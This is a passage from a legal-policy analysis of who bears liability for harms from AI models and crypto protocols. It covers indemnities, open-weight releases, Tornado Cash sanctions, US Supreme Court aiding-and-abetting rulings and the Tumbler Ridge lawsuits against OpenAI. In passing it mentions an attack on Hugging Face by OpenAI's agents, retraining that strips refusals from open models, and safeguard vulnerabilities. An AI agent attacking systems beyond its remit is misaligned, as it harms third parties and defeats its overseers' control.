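OpenAI and Anthropic indemnify their customers against copyright and similar claims, meaning they promise to cover the losses. This suits the division by role fairly well, because they choose the training data and their customers cannot inspect it. They give no comparable promise for injuries. If the pharmacy paid $50,000 in fees last year and had to pay $1 million to a customer injured by a dose the model invented, the cap would limit what it could get back from OpenAI or Anthropic to $50,000, even if the model's error alone caused the injury.

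If the customer sues the model provider instead, the pharmacy might have to reimburse the provider under OpenAI's terms, because the claim arose from the pharmacy's application. Anthropic's indemnity clause is narrower and depends on the customer's inputs or on a breach of Anthropic's rules. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause in an extreme case, but a small deployer cannot count on that. Such contracts divide the loss by bargaining power as much as by role.

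None of these terms binds the injured customer, who never agreed to them. A contract creates obligations between its parties, whereas the duty to take care and the rules on defective products come from the general law. The cap therefore does not reduce what she can claim from either firm, and the indemnity determines only who reimburses whom after she has been paid. The use policy may still affect her case, because the provider can cite it as a precaution that the pharmacy ignored, and she can cite it as proof that the provider foresaw the danger.

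Contracts are more useful when they require firms to share information. For firms that modify a model below the one-third threshold, Orrick advises the provider to require prompt reports of changes, documentation and a right to audit, and to restrict risky modifications. These clauses would fill the gap that the Act leaves. Orrick also suggests that the modifier reimburse the provider for any fine caused by the modifier's breach. Providers of open models have less freedom to impose such terms, because a licence that restricts use too much does not count as open-source under the Act. The Commission does accept reasonable restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights.

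### Proposals for the firms in between

Teichmann proposes that the AI Office publish recommended clauses for contracts between model providers and the firms that build on their models, as the EU already does for transfers of personal data. Under these clauses the provider would supply the required documentation, report newly discovered risks and help correct them, and the firm building on the model would follow the instructions for use. Providers of models with systemic risk would also track the most significant products built on those models, so that they could quickly warn the firms that make them, much as a carmaker does in a recall.

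Recommended clauses would improve on terms that one side writes alone, and they would cost little. But they are voluntary, and a provider with many customers has little reason to accept obligations that its competitors avoid. The clauses on warnings are the most likely to succeed, because a provider that knows of a danger and stays silent already risks a negligence claim.

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, focus on firms that modify models. They begin with how hard it is to supervise so many firms. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Regulating all of these firms would be expensive and would burden the smallest most. It might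 also achieve little, since a firm that can access a model only through the provider's servers may be unable to find or fix a fault in it.

They therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both sides and adding a legal duty on the original developers to consider how others might modify their models and to guard against dangerous modifications where feasible. But a developer that is responsible for other people's changes may forbid them or monitor its customers closely. It may also have no practical way to prevent changes to an open-weight model.

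For this reason, Williams and colleagues expect that some firms that modify models will eventually need duties of their own. They suggest covering a firm only if the original model is already regulated and the firm either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had other reasons to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in the model's ability at dangerous tasks, or a large amount of further training. A covered firm would have to register and show that its version is acceptably safe.

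This test handles the most important cases better than the one-third threshold, because it would cover a firm that strips out a model's refusals however little computation the firm used. It is harder to apply, since a regulator would have to prove what the firm knew or had reason to believe. It might also miss a firm that weakens safeguards by accident, and people who remove them to commit crimes will not register. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, perhaps because the link is hard to prove. They would therefore have regulators collect evidence of such harm before imposing the duties.

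## Does a provider's control end when it releases the code or the model?

Williams and colleagues propose that AI developers guard against dangerous changes to their models where that is feasible. Feasibility depends on how the developer released the model. A firm that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who tries to remove its safeguards, but a firm that has published the model's parameters cannot. Crypto developers' control depends on the form of release in much the same way, and the table pairs three forms of release in crypto with their nearest equivalents in AI.

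| Form of release | What the provider can still see | What it can still change | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable contract | Every transaction, by address, on the public ledger | Nothing, though it can publish a new version | Nothing |
| Open-weight model | Nothing, once others run their own copies | Nothing in those copies, though it can publish a new version | Nothing |
| Front end | Visits to the site and the products on it | Listings and warnings | Access through the site, but not direct use of the contracts |
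| Hosted model | Requests and answers | The model and the filters around it | Any request, and all use except of stolen copies |
| Administrator keys | Activity in the protocol | The contracts, as far as the keys allow | Trading, and on some protocols the movement of funds |
| Power to update a model or close an account | Each customer's pattern of use | The model's behaviour for every customer | One customer's access, until that customer opens another account |

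Administrator keys closely resemble a provider's power over models and accounts, because one party can step in on everyone's behalf. Stablecoins, tokens that each stand for a dollar, show how much this power can do. According to *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026), the issuers of USDT and USDC have frozen at least $1.41 billion and $108 million respectively. More than 94% of the freezes had no matching public sanction from the Treasury, so the issuers were mostly making their own enforcement or compliance decisions. An issuer with that record can hardly argue that it cannot police its token. But some addresses held little or nothing when they were frozen, which suggests that their owners had already moved the money.

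Control over a hosted model is also imperfect. Ramakrishnan cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested, although he thinks such safeguards still give substantial protection.

The provider of a hosted model has more control over it than Uniswap Labs had over its protocol. People can bypass Uniswap's website and call the contracts directly, but they can reach a hosted model only through the provider's servers, unless someone steals it. The provider's position is closer to that of Samourai Wallet's founders, who could have ended the mixing by turning off their server.

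Nobody can recall an immutable contract or an open-weight model after its release, but a contract's makers can see misuse more directly. The founders of Tornado Cash could see on the public ledger that stolen money was entering the protocol, whereas a laboratory that publishes a model usually learns of misuse from victims, the police or the press.

### Where the comparison with crypto fails

A smart contract does what its code specifies, including any mistakes, so a skilled reader can work out in advance what it will do with a given input. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its parameters, because the model learned that behaviour from data. The provider has to test it, and Ramakrishnan notes that a little further training or some added software can greatly improve a model's performance at a task. People may therefore discover the best ways of drawing out a dangerous ability only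 after the release. A provider can fairly say that it did not foresee a particular use, but if it knows that it cannot foresee everything, it has more reason to be careful before a release that it cannot undo.

Released models also differ from immutable contracts in how useful an altered copy is. Anyone can copy and alter an immutable contract, but an altered copy of Uniswap starts with no coins in its pools and no customers, and the original keeps running unchanged. An altered copy of a model is useful at once, because somebody who removes the safeguards by retraining keeps nearly all of the ability that the original developer paid for. Researchers are working on safeguards that would survive retraining, but Ramakrishnan reports that they have not yet succeeded.

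Hacker and Holweg treat the output of a modified model as the joint product of the firm that trained it and the firm that customised it, with the second firm's influence growing as it customises the model more. They conclude that the original provider generally should not be liable for risks that arise only from how somebody else applies the model, except in cases such as a failure to warn of known limitations. This rule is sensible when a hospital tunes a model badly, but less convincing when a criminal removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, because the provider knew at release that somebody would try and a warning would not deter a criminal.

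The crypto statutes also apply only to people who perform a regulated act, such as running an exchange or transmitting money. A developer who has stopped performing the act has a strong defence, which is why the lawyers at Roman Storm's trial argued so much about what the founders still ran after 2020. In a negligence case over an AI model, the jury can consider whether the developer took reasonable care at any point, including the day it published the model. A developer may therefore have been careless in releasing a model in 2024 even if it can do nothing about the model in 2026.

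### A duty of care over the release itself

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that publishes a model without adequately testing whether it encourages self-harm. A teenager downloads a copy, and the model persuades the teenager to self-harm. If the developer had no commercial motive, American product liability almost certainly does not apply, because it covers only commercial sale and distribution. If the developer gave the model away to increase demand for something else it sells, product liability arguably applies. The ordinary duty of care applies in both cases, unless a court makes an exception for policy reasons.

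A developer could take reasonable care before release in several ways. It could retrain a copy of the model to find out what an attacker would get by doing the same. It could give the model first to researchers and the operators of critical systems, who could then repair weaknesses before everyone else had it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited early access to powerful models in this way, though neither was publishing the parameters. The developer could also offer the model only from its own servers.

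Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that giving a model away should not protect the developer from liability. He compares such protection to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits by people they had injured. A free hospital still has to operate carefully, and Choi argues that a laboratory giving away a model does too.

The duty would not ban open release. Outside researchers need a model's parameters to study how it works, and open models reduce the power of the few companies that run the best closed ones. In a negligence case, a court can consider these benefits when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

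Opponents reply that such a duty would have no clear limit. In an example Ramakrishnan uses against strict liability, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steals its contents. The theft was foreseeable in a general way, as are thousands of other misuses of a general-purpose model. After any of them, a lawyer could name a test that the developer had skipped, and insurers would struggle to price that risk. Some American courts have faced this problem before and ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences, even though some of those customers will predictably drive badly.

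Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may have to narrow the duty in many contexts, without saying exactly how, but he calls it indefensible to hold that developers should owe nothing at all for enabling misuse. One possible limit comes from *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognised that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. If a court confined the duty at release to similarly grave and foreseeable harm, it would apply to a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, but not to one that writes persuasive scam emails. Most victims of ordinary misuse would then have no claim against the developer, but developers would know which dangers to test for, and the list would be short enough to work through.

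A court would also have to ask how much a release added to what criminals already had. Publishing a model changes little if an equally capable one is already online, but every developer could then excuse itself by pointing to the others' models. The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones.

Anyone can therefore soon run, without a provider's supervision, a model roughly as capable as the best hosted models were a little earlier. The delay still gives software makers some time to use the stronger closed models to find and repair flaws in their software. A duty to postpone release until they have had that time would be easier to define than a duty to prevent misuse.

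### What the sanctions on Tornado Cash achieved

The duty at release matters less if the authorities can restrain software after its makers have given up control. The United States tried to do this with its sanctions on Tornado Cash, which were in force from August 2022 to March 2025. The pools' code was immutable, so the sanctions left it unchanged.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compared activity in Tornado Cash's ether pools before and after the sanctions announcement, using Ethereum data from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Total transactions fell by 72%. The main websites went offline, and some large exchanges began blocking transactions involving the sanctioned addresses.

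The pools' balances recovered better than their traffic did. After a rush of withdrawals, every pool except the largest, which takes deposits of 100 ether, went on to hold more on average than before the sanctions. This comparison overstates the recovery, because the earlier average includes 2020, when the pools were new and held little. But the money left in the pools still matters, because unclaimed deposits make each withdrawal harder to trace.

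The study also followed the block builders, firms that select the transactions for most new blocks on Ethereum. If all of them had refused Tornado Cash transactions, the mixer would have been close to unusable without any change to its code. Not all of them refused, but builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including such transactions after a judge in Texas upheld the sanctions in August 2023, in the ruling that *Van Loon* later reversed. From then on, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the studied builders processed went through one firm, Titan Builder, which had built about 11% of Ethereum's blocks since it started. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15% to 23% less in priority fees, so money does not explain why some builders continued. Brownworth and colleagues think these builders had philosophical reasons.

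This is good evidence that people can restrict a program that nobody controls, as long as it depends on other businesses that have something to lose. *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, a count by the data company Bitquery of every deposit on Ethereum from 2019 to August 2026, shows that the program depends in the same way on relayers, who submit withdrawals for a fee. Seven of the ten biggest relayers never returned after the sanctions, and deposits fell by 90% within two months.

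The sources disagree about what happened later. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, examined Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 19 June 2025 and found falls of more than 90% on all three, even though the other two have weaker ties to the United States. They suggest that major wallets apply the same compliance checks on every chain. They also report that after the Treasury lifted the sanctions, pool balances kept falling and use did not recover.

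Bitquery found the opposite on both points. It calculated that the balance on Ethereum rose by 43% between September 2022 and June 2023, and that deposits in April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, were 69% higher than in March. The studies differ on the later revival partly because the other one ended three months after the delisting, when the numbers were still small compared with those of 2022. Bitquery is more likely to be right about the balances, since Brownworth and colleagues also found them growing. Cristodaro and colleagues report an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum before the sanctions, which is inconsistent with their own total of about 202,000 deposits over five and a half years.

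Bitquery's figures for 2026 show more deposits into the mixer from fewer users. It received 11,419 deposits in July, a monthly record, but 65% of them went into the smallest pool and accounted for less than 1% of the ether deposited. In August the pools held 273,304 ether, more than at any time before the sanctions. About a third fewer people were using them, and the ten biggest depositors supplied 13% of the money, double their earlier share.

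The people who left Tornado Cash after the sanctions seem to have been mostly lawful users. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) reports that about 14% of depositors had funded their wallets from centralised exchanges before the sanctions, and fewer than 3% afterwards. Exchanges that follow the rules know who their customers are, so the drop suggests that people with nothing to hide stayed away. It is not proof, because lawful users could also have passed money through a second wallet to avoid trouble. The paper cites a separate study in which attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of security incidents on Ethereum up to the middle of 2025. In July 2026, a hacker moved $44 million through the mixer in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

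Many people who still wanted privacy moved to Railgun, a mixer that since 2023 has checked deposits against lists of addresses linked to hacks and scams. Its share of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network grew from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. Its users have to trust the firms that keep the lists. But its growth supports the reasoning of the Dutch judges who convicted Alexey Pertsev partly because Tornado Cash had no such safeguard, since designers can include one before they give up control and still attract enough users.

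The sanctions are an imperfect guide to what liability would achieve, because they put everyone who dealt with the mixer at legal risk, while a judgment against the founders would have bound only them. An arrest also followed within days, so nobody can separate the effect of the legal threat from the effect of losing the websites. Cristodaro and colleagues note that they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison.

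Similar measures would probably achieve less against an open-weight model. A government could order model-sharing sites to remove it and cloud companies to stop running it, and casual users would drop away. Tornado Cash gives less privacy as people leave, because each user hides among the others, but a downloaded model works equally well however few people use it. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it without a website, relayer or block builder. That makes the developer's care before release more important for models than for mixers.

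### How lawmakers have treated open release

European lawmakers have exempted many open releases, mainly to avoid discouraging research. The AI Act does not apply to free and open-source AI systems unless somebody markets them for a high-risk use or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. Open general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from most of the paperwork, though their providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A provider can lose the exemption if its licence is restrictive. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence with a limit based on the number of users does not count as open source.

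The Act's heavier duties for models with systemic risk only partly suit a published model. The provider can test the model and reduce its dangers before publication, but afterwards it cannot reduce the dangers of copies that other people hold.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), exempts free and open-source software only if its makers do not supply it commercially. Posting the software on a public repository does not by itself count as commercial supply. Charging a price does, and so does taking users' personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is uncertain whether the exemption protects a company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid services, because the directive also covers products that a business supplies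 free of charge.

Suppose a university publishes a free model and the pharmacy builds its chatbot on it. If the model gives a false and dangerous dose, the customer can claim from the pharmacy but not from the university, because the directive holds a business liable for defects in a free component it puts into a commercial product. A teenager who downloads the model and is harmed by using it directly has no claim under the directive and must rely on national negligence law.

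The directive's definition of control also fits open models poorly. It treats a product as under its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. That is reasonable for a phone, which usually installs the updates. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a safer version too, but people who want the unsafe one will keep it. If courts read the rule literally, a commercial publisher would remain responsible for copies it can neither find nor change.

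California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made responsibility for a modified model depend on how much was spent modifying it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care over later versions as well as its own, unless somebody had retrained the model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. Anyone who did so would have become the developer of a new model. If a criminal had spent $5,000 on removing the safeguards, the original developer would still have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to guard against this. The EU's one-third threshold, by contrast, mainly determines who has to document a model.

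Developers of open models had complained that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers, and legislators amended the bill to limit its shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled. The duty of care remained, and for an open-weight model it would have applied mostly to the decision to publish. It covered only critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain kinds of attack. Opponents of a duty at release say this sort of limit is missing, but Andrew Ng and other defenders of open models still opposed the bill.

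## How much must a provider know about misuse before it is responsible?

A provider that keeps control after release, such as the operator of a hosted model, can stop a misuser only if it learns of the misuse. Courts in effect distinguish three degrees of knowledge. An email company, for example, has general awareness if it knows that some of its users are criminals, as any large email company does. It knows of a pattern if it knows that one kind of crime is common on its service, for example because its staff find a thousand fake invoices a month. It knows of a culprit if it knows that a particular account holder is sending fake invoices now.

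| Legal rule | What the provider has to know |
|---|---|
| Licensing rules for exchanges and brokers | Nothing about misuse |
| Strict product liability | Nothing, but the claimant must prove a defect |
| Negligence | Nothing, if a careful company would have foreseen the danger; awareness of a pattern helps to prove that |
| The crime of knowingly transmitting criminal money | That the money comes from a crime or is meant to support one |
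| Aiding and abetting | Usually the culprit, and the provider must also have helped; a pattern is enough only if the help was pervasive |
| Contributory copyright infringement | No degree of knowledge is enough unless the provider intended customers to infringe |

The last two rows of the table rest on three recent decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court, all of which the providers won.

### Twitter, Smith & Wesson and Cox

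In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that lets American victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack by knowingly giving substantial assistance. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, removed too little of its material, and recommended some of it to users.

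The Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas read "aids and abets" to mean "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* reports. Helping ISIS in general was not enough; the companies had to have helped with the nightclub attack itself. Their algorithms matched all content to users in the same way, so ISIS got no special treatment. The companies had also failed to remove ISIS, but Thomas was unwilling to treat inaction as help without strong proof of both assistance and knowledge. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* notes that the ruling may shape any area of law where a statute leaves "aiding and abetting" undefined. Judge Failla relied on the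 same approach in *Risley*, where Uniswap's general awareness of scam tokens was not actual knowledge of a specific fraud.

Thomas left some room for holding a supplier of routine services liable if it supplied them in an unusual way, or if its goods were so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group amounted to helping with a foreseeable attack. The exception for dangerous goods could matter for an AI model that is good at designing weapons.

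*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) concerned knowledge of a pattern of misuse. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over guns that reached its drug cartels. A 2005 statute bars most suits against gun makers over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted unlawful sales by dealers, not merely that they had been negligent. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, had little doubt that such sales happened and that the manufacturers knew it, but Mexico still lost, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025).

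Mexico had not named any dealer who broke the law. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that the manufacturers followed what individual dealers did two steps down the chain. Kagan accepted that a company can aid a category of crime without knowing each criminal, but only if its help is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Selling to everyone on the same terms did not meet that standard.

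She contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although federal officials had warned it that doctors who broke the law were buying from it.

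The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) is the ruling most favourable to providers. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, but it terminated only 32 for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

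The justices heard argument in December 2025 and unanimously threw out the award on 25 March 2026. Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. According to the law professor Tyler Ochoa, the decision apparently abandons an older test under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough (Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

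Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but for a narrower reason. The notices identified connections rather than people, so Cox could not tell who in a household, or which customer of a smaller internet company that bought access from Cox, had shared the music. Sotomayor thought a court could sometimes infer that a provider intended to help if it knew who would infringe. Her example was someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. She objected that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection, without being liable, to a customer who says a rival has just cut him off for years of piracy.

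### When supplying a service becomes taking part

All three rulings favour a service that many people use lawfully and that treats its customers alike. A provider starts to take part in a crime when it promotes the criminal use, gives the criminal special treatment, or adapts the service to the crime.

Suppose a fraudulent call centre buys access to a hosted model on ordinary terms. If nobody at the provider knows what the call centre does, the provider has not aided the fraud. If a salesman finds out and offers a bulk discount, and an engineer then tunes the model to persuade elderly people to transfer money, the provider is in much the same position as the morphine pharmacy. The uncertain case is a provider that finds out and simply leaves the account open. In copyright, *Cox* protects it. For fraud, Sotomayor's reasoning would let a jury infer intent from near-certain knowledge, but Thomas's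 reluctance to punish inaction weighs against liability.

*Cox* interprets only copyright law, but in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, the law professor Ronald Mann expects lawyers to cite the case in disputes over AI systems that go wrong in ways no one designed.

The comparison with social media helps AI companies less than it seems to, because Twitter's algorithms distributed what ISIS had written, whereas a model writes something new for each user. If a user explains that he wants to empty strangers' bank accounts and the model writes the program for him, it has given him help tailored to that crime. But the provider must also know about the misuse. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, and no employee reads most conversations. Courts have not settled whether a warning that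 the provider's software raised, but no person has read, counts as the company's knowledge. If it does, a large provider will know of more crimes than its staff could investigate, but if it does not, a provider can avoid knowledge by leaving all the checking to software.

### Why negligence needs less

An ordinary negligence claim concerns the provider's own carelessness, so these decisions do not limit it, because their plaintiffs were suing over other people's wrongs. Judge Conway could therefore let Garcia's negligence claim proceed without asking whether the companies knew that her son was in danger. A provider that knows only of a pattern of misuse, or ought to have noticed one, can be liable if a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm.

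The claimant's main obstacle is showing that the provider owed a duty of care. American courts generally do not require a defendant to protect others from a third person's crime unless the defendant helped create the danger or has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. Legislators can also bar such claims, as Congress largely did for gun makers, though it has passed no similar law for AI.

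### What an AI provider can know

A provider that hosts a model can learn a great deal about how people use it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by a Chinese state agency had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. It spent ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims. Anthropic knew which accounts were responsible, whereas an internet provider like Cox rarely does.

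Providers also publish evidence of how often their users are at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over 1.2 million people. A company that has published such a figure can hardly argue that it could not foresee a suicidal user, and a jury could treat the estimate as a reason to expect better safeguards.

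A model provider learns less from business accounts. A tutoring company may send a hundred thousand pupils' questions through one account, without names, and the provider then has no direct relationship with the individual users, just as Cox had none with the customers of the smaller companies it supplied. Some businesses, such as hospitals and banks, also need to be sure that nobody else keeps their data. Under its terms as of 2025, OpenAI normally kept business customers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but it could agree with a customer to keep none. In that case, software can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later review a month of conversations that together show someone preparing a crime. Confidentiality is a legitimate reason for a provider to know less, but it also suits a provider that would prefer not to know about misuse.

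### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, and OpenAI staff debated alerting the police but decided against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch and on a court order. She later opened a second account. After the shooting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted law enforcement.

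Victims, relatives and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in federal court in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims after thirty people joined. Teachers, students and a principal allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Some plaintiffs say that the company's global affairs team, which handles its politics and public image, overruled recommendations to call the police, but OpenAI denies this (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia, which sued on 21 September, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming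 OpenAI In School Shooting*).

OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, where most witnesses are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued the cases depend on local policing, mental health care and gun regulation. On 7 December it also asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police.

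The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting. The aiding claim looks weak. Staff knew that one user had talked about gun violence, which is more specific than anything Twitter or the gun makers knew. But nothing public so far suggests that staff were certain of an attack or wanted it to succeed, and OpenAI banned the user's account rather than giving it special treatment.

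Negligence is a closer question, and OpenAI's defence depends on a comparison with psychotherapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI says it has no such special duty. It can also cite *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), in which the same court rejected a claim against officials who had released a young offender without warning the neighbourhood. He had threatened to kill an unspecified child there, and he did so within a day of his release. If a court applied that reasoning to OpenAI, the plaintiffs might have to show that the chats pointed to identifiable victims.

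Apart from any duty to warn, the plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI was careless in its own service, by giving dangerous answers or by letting a banned user return. OpenAI says ChatGPT turned down over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. That is good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but it also suggests that the software had repeatedly detected dangerous requests from the same user. OpenAI adds that she complained about updates to the model, said she would use another company's, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. That would make it harder to prove that its answers caused the shooting. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a call to the police would have prevented it.

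A general duty to report would be difficult to define. In a hypothetical case, a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk, and five of their owners go on to attack somebody. Reporting every account would send the police after 9,995 people who were writing fiction, venting anger or fantasising, and some users would stop confiding in a chatbot that had been urging them to get help. But if trained reviewers could narrow the list to 100 accounts, including those of four of the five attackers, failing to report those 100 would look careless. A trial could establish how well OpenAI's reviewers could make such distinctions in June 2025. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to report.

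### Why knowledge rules reward ignorance

OpenAI's staff faced a hard decision because the company monitored for misuse. If it had monitored nothing, nobody could accuse it of ignoring a warning. In Garcia's case, Google's internal research on LaMDA likewise counted against it. The fallback argument in *Risley* was that Uniswap had deliberately avoided the truth. That argument requires the company to have already suspected something, so it would rarely work against one that never starts monitoring.

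Negligence law is better in principle, because a company that did not test its product can be liable for what a careful company's tests would have found. In practice the claimant needs evidence, and the best evidence is often the company's own tests, which can make companies reluctant to investigate risks and disclose them. Ramakrishnan finds this reluctance especially disturbing, because society depends on the developers to discover the risks.

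A company can save money by not testing its model. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that the model has a flaw that will cause $100 million of harm. A $1 million test would find the flaw, and repairing it would cost $40 million. If the company does not test, the victims have only a 10% chance of proving carelessness, so it expects to pay $2 million in damages (a fifth of a tenth of $100 million). If it tests, it expects to pay $9 million, which covers the test and a fifth of the repair cost. Not testing saves the company $7 million, although testing would prevent $20 million of expected harm.

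The obvious remedy is to make companies pay for failing to test. If courts treated the missing test as carelessness and the victims' chance of winning rose to 90%, the untested model's expected cost to the company would be $18 million, and testing would be cheaper. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would have a similar effect, because the jury could infer carelessness from the model's behaviour without any documents. A regulator could also require the test, as the EU's AI Act does for models with systemic risk. But somebody has to decide which tests count, and a company can complete a fixed list of tests without looking for dangers that nobody thought to include.

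Incident-reporting laws cover what a company finds after release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents listed in the law do not include a user's talk about guns, which is what OpenAI's staff saw.

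The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that monitors less has less to report. OpenAI did not discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face on its own. SB 53 partly makes up for this gap by protecting certain employees who report dangers, since they may report something that managers preferred not to pursue.

A third remedy is to protect candid reports. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty, though it can still record the violation. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but does not make their contents privileged in a lawsuit. Some jurisdictions also protect apologies. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 bars plaintiffs from using an apology to prove fault, but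 American federal courts have no general rule of that kind. Altman's letter may therefore be more useful to the plaintiffs if the cases stay in California.

If the law protects companies that voluntarily report incidents, it should only stop plaintiffs from using the report as proof of fault. Plaintiffs should still be free to prove the same facts from witnesses and records. Illinois's SB 3444 would go much further by shielding many developers that publish safety reports from liability for a disaster itself.

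### Evidence that companies look less

Most of the evidence that liability discourages providers from looking for misuse comes from outside AI, and much of it is testimony. The clearest legal example is a pair of rulings from the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, which did not review what others posted on its service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter. In 1995 a New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post because it screened its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services that moderate other people's posts. The two rulings gave services a reason not to screen posts, but they don't show how many companies acted on it.

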